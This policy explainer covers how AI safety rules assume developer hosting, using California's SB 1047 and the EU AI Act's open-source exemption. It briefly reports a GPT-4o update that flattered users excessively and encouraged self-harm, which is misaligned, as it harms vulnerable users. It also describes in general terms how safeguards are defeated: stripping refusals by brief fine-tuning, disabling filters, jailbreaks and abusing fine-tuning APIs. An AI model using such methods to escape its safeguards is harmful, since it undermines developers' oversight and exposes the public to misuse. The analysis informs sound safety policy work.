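# AI safety rules that assume the developer keeps control, and what they ask of open-weight releases

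## What a developer controls when it hosts a model, and what it gives up by publishing the weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called weights or parameters, are set during training and determine how the model responds to what a user types. Once training ends, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests sent there, or it can put the weights online for anyone to download.

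Many AI safety rules, in statutes and in companies' own policies, assume that the developer hosts the model. They require the developer to watch how people use the model, keep its safeguards working, and patch or withdraw it if something goes wrong. A company that has published the weights mostly cannot do these things. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that is a fault in the rules or a reason not to publish.

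### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and get replies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though its developer may still keep the training data and code private.

An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. In software, open source means that outsiders can inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole program. The Open Source Initiative maintains the usual definition, and its version for AI also calls for an explanation of how the training data was put together. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes that explanation.

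Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain them for a new use, even if the developer withholds the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders need the data and code to reproduce a model from scratch, but only the weights to repurpose it. Withholding the data and code therefore matters less for safety than it might seem.

### One request on two routes

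When someone asks a hosted model to write code that breaks into a company's network, the server first checks the account that sent the request. The developer may have verified the customer's identity, a practice that banks call "know your customer", and may already have barred this one. Next, an input filter, often a smaller model trained for the purpose, scans the request for signs of harmful use and can block it. If the request passes, it reaches the model, which is also trained to refuse such requests. An output filter then scans the answer before the user sees it. Finally, the server logs the exchange so that staff or monitoring software can later notice, for example, that one account has asked for thirty small pieces of the same attack.

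If the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request at home, the developer has no account to check, and no input or output filter runs unless the user chooses to run one. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside their weights, and these help honest businesses that build products on the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Any log the software keeps is stored on the user's own disk.

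Of the five steps, only the model is left, along with any refusals its developer trained into it. The user can now remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of new data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that undoing current protections takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes. How much harder developers can make this is the problem of tamper resistance. Many users don't need to do the fine-tuning themselves, since by Casper and colleagues' count, others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

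### Four kinds of control

A host that runs all five steps has four kinds of control over its model:

- **Seeing use:** it can read or scan what people ask and what the model answers.
- **Filtering use:** it can block a particular request or answer.
- **Cutting off users:** it can refuse service to a person or a company.
- **Changing or withdrawing the model:** it can patch the model, go back to an earlier version or switch it off, and every user gets the change at once.

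For copies that people run themselves, the developer loses the first three as soon as the download finishes. Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the fourth. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three million a month and describe the release as irreversible. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it couldn't make people who have the old one switch.

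A developer keeps some control after publishing a model's weights. It can take the file down, and although this doesn't remove existing copies, the UK AI Security Institute judges that it can still slow the spread. The institute also suggests offering a safer replacement so that a harmful model becomes obsolete sooner. Download counts give a rough idea of a model's reach, and researchers are developing ways to recognise a model's descendants from their weights alone, but the developer can't learn from either what people are doing with their copies.

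A developer that publishes the weights keeps more control if it also sells hosted access, as many do. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 in its own apps and API, and promised on its Kimi blog to release the weights by November 4. For those twelve days Moonshot had all four kinds of control over everyone who used the model. It still has them over customers who stay with its service, but it can no longer stop a banned customer from using the model, because the customer can get it elsewhere.

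People who use an open-weight model outside the developer's own service will often go through another hosting company. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use it have to rent access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Such a company could check accounts, filter requests and keep logs much as a developer does, so a good deal of open-weight use could be monitored, though not by the developer. A determined user can avoid this by choosing a host that doesn't monitor use or by buying the hardware.

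Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. Users get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat a refusal. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning through an API, and researchers have used that service to remove safety training without having the weights. Logs help only if someone acts on them, and in the GPT-4o case people outside the company found the fault after the update had gone out. The host's advantage is that it can respond when a safeguard fails.

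### Between closed and open

Developers have options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum from systems a company uses only internally, through various kinds of hosted access, to the release of weights, data and code together. In Zhang's account, the developer keeps the ability to update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down only until the weights become public.

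The simplest intermediate form is gated access, in which a developer first lets in a limited group of testers. In a staged release, the developer then widens the group, watches what happens at each stage, and publishes the weights last or not at all. A fine-tuning API goes further by letting customers adapt the model to their own purposes while the weights stay on the server.

Casper and colleagues also discuss three more technical arrangements:

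- In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the user never holds all of it. The two halves have to exchange data for every word the model writes, which makes it slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part.
- Hardware locking ties the weights to particular secure chips. Few smaller developers could afford the equipment.
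- With homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted, a developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only party able to prepare inputs for it. Present methods cope with models of tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times larger.

None of the three is an open-weight release in the ordinary sense, because users cannot run the whole model on their own. Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps toward one. For a frontier model in 2026, the practical choices are still gated access, an API or a download.

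### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of the current rules began as company policy. A frontier safety framework sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Zhang describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which the company applies safeguards it chose in advance if a model's measured abilities cross a stated threshold. Nearly all of them set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for cyberattacks.

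Most of the "then" clauses require the developer to host the model. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the company might restrict it to verified users, which requires accounts the company can close. Filters and misuse monitoring also work only when requests pass through the company's machines. If the model crosses a higher threshold, the company might not release it to the public at all, as Anthropic decided with its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Withholding is the only one of these responses that a developer of open-weight models can carry out equally well, and only before it publishes the weights.

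The most likely reason for this slant is that the companies with the most capable models mostly host them, and they wrote down the measures they already used. Developers of open-weight models contributed less. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found that the French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta had a framework but had just released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against it.

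Hosting also lets a developer release a model whose risks are still uncertain, because it can monitor use closely and tighten safeguards later. According to Zhang, Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that even extensive testing could not rule out its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that plans to publish weights has to settle that question before release, using the same inconclusive tests.

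### What openness offers, and the dispute over the rules

Publishing the weights also has benefits. Outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission and without relying on the developer's description of it. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, for instance, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A hospital or a law firm can also keep its documents private by running the model on its own machines. When Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, it said customers wanted to use their own hardware and customise models with their own data.

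Open weights also spread the market across more companies, because any company can host the model and compete on price. They can benefit the developer too. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could bring the model to far more users than Moonshot's own machines could serve.

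Advocates of open models argue that rules about monitoring, patching and withdrawal write the practices of closed companies into law. They say these rules penalise a way of distributing software, regardless of how dangerous the particular model is.

Critics answer that a developer that cannot meet a safety duty should not release a dangerous model. In their view, the developer chose to give up control, so it cannot use its lack of control as an excuse.

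### Where open-weight models stand at the end of 2026

The importance of this dispute depends partly on how capable open-weight models are and on their marginal risk, the danger they add to what existing models and tools already make possible. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index of benchmarks.

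On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures grow daily until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The figures don't count any models that closed companies have built but not released.

Benchmarks may somewhat overstate how capable open models are. Amazon tested Ergo and its rivals on DeepSWE, a public set of software engineering tasks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. It also tested them on private tasks whose data it keeps out of training. On the longest of those, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. Amazon chose these tasks itself, but it was selling an open-weight model and had little reason to make closed ones look good. Open models that are three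 months behind on the index can therefore be much further behind on long, unfamiliar work.

Open models have improved quickly at hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. When the company tested how often its models could exploit real software vulnerabilities, the published version succeeded on 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for Kimi K3, released in July.

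## California's SB 1047: the duty to be able to shut a model down

The complaint that safety rules assume the developer hosts the model became prominent in 2024 over California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced on February 7. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, a power that opponents called a "kill switch". Developers cannot shut down downloaded copies, so advocates of open models feared the bill would in effect forbid publishing the weights.

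The legislature amended the bill ten times and passed it at the end of August. The amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. They kept another duty, to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it caused a catastrophe, which would have been a greater burden on anyone publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

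### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training took both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for operations.

The bill was aimed at extreme events, which it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it by acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other comparably grave harms counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere,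 which is a version of the marginal-risk test.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care a reasonable person would take in the same position.

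The state's Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could owe damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

### How the shutdown duty changed

The April 8 text of the bill, which the Senate had already amended twice, defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other private group, which would include a stranger with a downloaded copy. On that reading, a developer subject to the duty could not publish weights at all, because it would lose the ability to stop the copies. If "a person" meant only the developer, the duty would cover only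 the machines it owned or rented.

Under the April text, a developer could avoid the shutdown duty by making a "positive safety determination". This meant certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The test is sensible for open weights, which people will certainly fine-tune, but demanding for a frontier model.

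The same text also required developers to keep re-evaluating their safeguards, as far as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. Like the shutdown duty, this requirement plainly assumed that the developer would keep control of the model.

The April text placed all the duties on a covered model's original developer, however much someone else spent modifying it, as Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* explained.

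*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, describes a revised bill in which the shutdown requirement covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

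In August the legislature limited shutdown of the covered model itself, as well as its derivatives, to what the developer controlled. It did the same for reports of safety incidents involving derivatives. It also added a cost to the line for modifiers, who would now become developers only if their fine-tuning cost more than $10 million as well as passing 3 × 10^25 operations. (The EU has its own rule for deciding when a modifier becomes responsible.)

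### A stranger modifies a published model

Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and then publishes the weights. A stranger spends $45,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, then uses the modified model in a power grid attack that causes $600 million in damage.

The stranger's budget is realistic. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, described a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that answered questions about Taiwan and the Uyghurs quite differently from the original. The modification took about 0.03% of the original training time. The same share of a $150 million training run is $45,000, less than a two-hundredth of what the stranger would have had to spend to count as a developer under the final bill.

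| | April 8 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company be able to shut down the stranger's copy? | Arguably yes, unless it had made a positive safety determination | No |
| What did the company owe before publishing? | That determination, or reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from making a harmful derivative | Tests that allowed for modification, reasonable care over safeguards, and no release if an unreasonable risk remained |
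| What did the stranger owe under the bill? | Nothing | Nothing |

The stranger would have committed serious crimes under other laws. Under the final text, the company would have been liable only if the Attorney General showed that it broke one of its duties, for instance by never testing what the model could do without its refusals. The company could have argued that the stranger would have succeeded anyway. If the state won, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $15 million, plus damages.

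An outsider who spent $12 million and used 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune the model would have become a developer too, with the full set of duties. The original company would still have kept some responsibility, because its protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" that could cause a critical harm.

The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, the stranger's $45,000 version is not a fine-tuned derivative. This probably would not have protected the company, which also had to take reasonable care that the original model did not "materially enable" a critical harm. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or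 modified version of a covered model.

### Objections that the amendments answered

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI and helped develop the fine-tuning methods that language models now use, was an early critic of the bill. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he listed mandatory shutdowns among the burdens that would fall hardest on open-source developers.

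In May, Wiener (2024) replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had open-sourced its model. He argued that this made the provision friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. In July, he wrote to the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In that letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he maintained that this had always been his intent and that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear".

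The bill's wording did not yet make it quite clear whether the shutdown duty covered downloaded copies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in open-source AI developers, argued on August 2 that the word "controlled" applied only to derivatives, so covered models themselves would need a kill switch wherever they were. The gap was real but less serious than the firm suggested. The bill already classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy, which the developer did not control, was probably outside the duty. The August amendments closed the gap, so the kill-switch objection no longer applied to published weights.

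Andreessen Horowitz also complained that startups could fall under the bill by fine-tuning someone else's model, however little it cost. The $10 million threshold addressed this complaint but did not help the original publisher. If someone modified a model and spent less than the threshold, the publisher was the only party with a duty under the bill to guard against what that person made.

### The objection that survived

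Howard's broader objection was that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a word processor, and its maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, made the same comparison in a joint letter on August 8. They added that developers could not control their users without damaging those users' privacy. They were especially worried about a requirement that developers identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, which they thought would be difficult or impossible to certify responsibly.

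The legislature partly accommodated them by replacing reasonable assurance with reasonable care, a standard that concerns how the developer behaved rather than whether it could vouch for the result. It also dropped the criminal penalty for false certification. Wiener had argued all along that the bill added little to existing law, since anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That argument is weak for the harms this bill covers, because people hurt in an attack on a power grid have no contract with the developer.

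The reasonable care standard still left publishers of open weights in a difficult position. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and it is easy to foresee that someone will remove the refusals from a published model. The bill itself required developers to test for modifications, so a publisher could not have claimed to be surprised by one. The publisher would also have had to take all its precautions before release.

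The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A licence that made each modifier responsible for the results would therefore not have protected the company that wrote it.

Howard concluded that nobody could release a model if they first had to show it was safe, because a developer can build safeguards into a system but not into a model. He overstated this. The bill forbade release only if there was an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, so a developer could still publish a model that lacked the dangerous capability. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. But Howard's doubts about safeguards inside a model were reasonable, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after Moonshot removed such material.

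Howard's alternative was to regulate deployment, meaning running a model in a product or service, but not the release of weights. This would work against a business that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers. In the power-grid example, however, the only deployer is the attacker, who is already breaking the law. Howard acknowledged that other developers could always remove the safeguards from open-source software, and that this kind of regulation can only define what is illegal.

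SB 1047 contained one shutdown duty that did not depend on the developer. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut off the machines of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped someone from building a new frontier model on top of published weights, but a $45,000 fine-tuning job would have been far too small to trigger it.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, from a group of the bill's opponents, accepted that the bill banned no existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Whether this was right depended on what frontier models would be able to do. Wiener wrote in May 2024 that existing models lacked the hazardous capabilities and that the next generation probably would lack them too. The opponents' prediction looks stronger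 in 2026, now that Anthropic has been unable to rule out such a capability in Claude Opus 4.6. A careful developer might find it hard to publish the weights of such a model under SB 1047. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to stop such a release.

### The veto

Newsom gave different reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the basic tasks of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

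Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Newsom's veto message does not mention open source, open weights or the shutdown duty. He worried about curtailing innovation, and his interest in how people use a model resembles Howard's preference for regulating deployment, but he applied both points to large models in general. His complaint about smaller models could even support a law that covered more open-weight releases. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a shutdown duty can't work for open models, or that the governor accepted the case against liability for modified copies. The following year California passed SB 53, a narrower law based mainly on disclosure, which left both questions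 unsettled.

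## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and where it stops

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which are the only ones subject to the Act's heavier safety duties.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on the model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that offers weights for download as part of a commercial activity is a provider, even if it charges nothing and someone else runs the website that holds the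 files. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will follow its own interpretation when it enforces this part of the Act.

### What an exempt provider avoids and what it still owes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act free the provider of a qualifying open-source model from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities to request
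- supplying documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The provider still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting authors' and publishers' decisions to reserve their works from data mining. It also has to publish a summary of the content it used for training and cooperate with the authorities.

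Recital 104 of the Act explains this split. Publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions makes the model fairly transparent, but reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

None of the three duties requires control over the model after release. A developer can write documentation for published weights as easily as for a hosted model. The exemption saves a small team time and money, but it doesn't address the complaint that safety rules assume the developer hosts the model.

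### The conditions

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider also can't make money from access to the model, and the Commission interprets this restriction broadly.

| | Allowed | Disqualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Identity checks for safety, if they don't unfairly discriminate | Payment or other limits on who can obtain the model |
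| Use | Proportionate bans on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights | Research-only or non-commercial terms; an extra licence above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses |
| Redistribution | Requiring credit, or the same licence for derivatives | A ban on passing the model on |
| Money | Optional paid support or premium versions | Free academic use but paid business use; compulsory support contracts; access only through the provider's own paid or ad-funded site |
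| Personal data | Processing strictly for the model's security, with no commercial gain | Any other processing of personal data as a condition of access |

The Commission's guidelines are not entirely consistent about restrictions on use. In one paragraph the Commission allows only conditions about credit and onward licensing, but a few paragraphs later it also accepts safety terms that are proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria. A ban on using the model to build biological weapons would presumably pass, but it is harder to predict whether a long list of forbidden uses would. Meta's Llama licence has a simpler problem, because it requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

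A company can sell hosted access and still qualify for the exemption, as long as people can also download the model freely. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not have met the conditions during the twelve days when it was available only through Moonshot's own service, whatever its capabilities. A provider that offers hosted access before publishing the weights therefore has to do the paperwork in the meantime, which slightly discourages staged releases.

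The provider must publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information covers the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The provider does not have to publish the training data.

Some open-source advocates think the exemption's conditions are too weak. inno3's *Open Source and AI* objects that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. It also argues that the definition invites "open washing", in which companies call a model open but restrict how people may use it. The Commission's licence test rules out many such restrictions, however. Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open washing for presenting Mistral Large 3 as open-source while withholding its training data. Missing data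 matters more for science and copyright than for misuse, since an attacker needs only the weights.

### The cut-off at 10^25 operations

A provider loses the exemption if its model has "systemic risk", whatever the licence. This category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards this.

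A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. The Commission should therefore often learn of a model well before anyone can download it.

In its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and would usually try to show with benchmark results or forecasts that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

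The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the category. For example, Moonshot could not get Kimi K3.1 Pro out of it by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, unless this also left the model's general abilities well below the frontier.

Open-weight developers may have a better argument in the definition's phrase "most advanced". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A strict reading of the definition would let nearly all open-weight developers argue that their models aren't among the most advanced. The Commission would also consider how far the training compute exceeded 10^25, and its guidelines don't specify how large a capability gap is enough.

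A relative standard makes some sense if the concern is marginal risk, because a model adds less danger when people can already use a better one. But the better model is usually hosted, with filters and account checks, so a model with published weights may be more useful to an attacker even if it is four months behind.

The rules for counting operations leave another gap when developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Developers must count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation that trained the larger model. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, in which case the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

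### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission says the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it compares the computation used for the modification with a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original model.

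This threshold is high. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a modifier would become a provider at about 1.3 × 10^25. The fine-tuning job that Howard described, at 0.03% of the original training, would take about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of that.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers by accident.

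The EU indicator scales with the compute used to train the original model, whereas SB 1047 used a fixed number. An outsider who spent $12 million and 4 × 10^25 operations modifying a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have counted as a developer under the California bill. The EU indicator for that model would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so the same outsider would probably have no obligations as a provider.

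A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must meet the full set of safety duties.

The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including those that remove refusals. The publisher of the weights would be the only party with a duty to prepare for them, as under the final version of SB 1047.

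A developer outside the EU can avoid this position by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. A company that nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. A model with this exclusion would presumably fail the open-source test, but a developer with no provider duties in the EU wouldn't need the exemption.

### Whether the exemption stops in the right place

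The case for the cut-off is that harm depends on what a model can do, which a licence doesn't change. An attacker gets the same help from a model under a permissive licence as from a stolen copy of a proprietary one. Recital 104 reflects this view by treating openness as a reason to waive transparency duties but not as a sufficient reason to waive safety duties. Without a cut-off, companies would also have an incentive to escape their safety duties by publishing the weights, which would give up the means of carrying those duties out.

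One argument against the exemption is that it ends where the duties become hardest for open releases. It excuses open developers below the systemic-risk threshold from documents they could easily write, but those above it have the same duties as any other provider of such a model, including continuous risk assessment and reporting serious incidents. The Commission applies risk assessment and mitigation to a model's whole lifecycle, which it defines as including use, and published weights can stay in use for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

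The threshold is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the Act presumes that a model from 2023 is as capable as today's most advanced models. Its provider could contest this, but a small open-source group may struggle to prepare the evidence. The Act directs the Commission to update the threshold when necessary.

European businesses may also have a particular interest in powerful open models, because a foreign government can't easily cut off a model that its developer can't switch off. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that US export controls briefly took Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. It describes the shutdown as one reason European companies are moving to Chinese models that they can run themselves.

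These objections support a higher threshold and better-designed duties more than they support a wider exemption. If a published model could help someone cause mass casualties, testing before release is more important because the developer can't monitor the model afterward. The argument against the threshold is strongest for old models that were trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations but are no longer close to the frontier.

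### Which open-weight models are above the line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models estimated to have been trained with at least 10^25 operations. The open-weight ones include Llama 3.1 405B, xAI's Grok-2 (3 × 10^25) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25). All three first appeared in 2024. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

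Newer models are harder to classify. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. It is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Mistral AI's legal documentation page, *Mistral Large 3.0*, classifies it as a general-purpose model and does not mention systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. On that basis, Mistral Large 3 would cross the threshold after about 41 trillion tokens, leaving aside any other computation that counts toward it. Mistral's classification is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without knowing how much data the company used.

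The same arithmetic suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro is above the threshold. If it uses the same share of its three trillion parameters for each token as Mistral Large 3 does, it would pass the threshold after training on about nine trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Moonshot may use a smaller share, so this is a rough estimate. Huxiu is wrong to treat 70 billion parameters as a legal cut-off, because the number of parameters alone does not determine whether a model is above the threshold.

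Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these developers have notified the European Commission, because notifications go through a confidential platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Among companies that publish weights, Mistral, OpenAI and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Non-signatories have to explain how they comply by other means, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

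Huxiu reports that in August 2026 Chinese model developers were also missing from the roughly 190 signatories of another code. That code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, so their absence isn't evidence of whether they comply with the safety duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

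Recalling a model has limited effect once its weights are published, because other people still have copies. The power to evaluate a model before release, described in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), is more useful. But the Act does not require a provider to wait for the Commission's approval after notifying it, so the AI Office would have to act quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

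The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could be especially useful for dealing with an exempt developer outside the EU, which has no representative there for the authorities to contact.

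An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the enforcement powers did. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change the open-source exemption or the cut-off. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows no amendments to *Article 53*, which contains the main exemption, or *Article 51*, which sets the 10^25 presumption.

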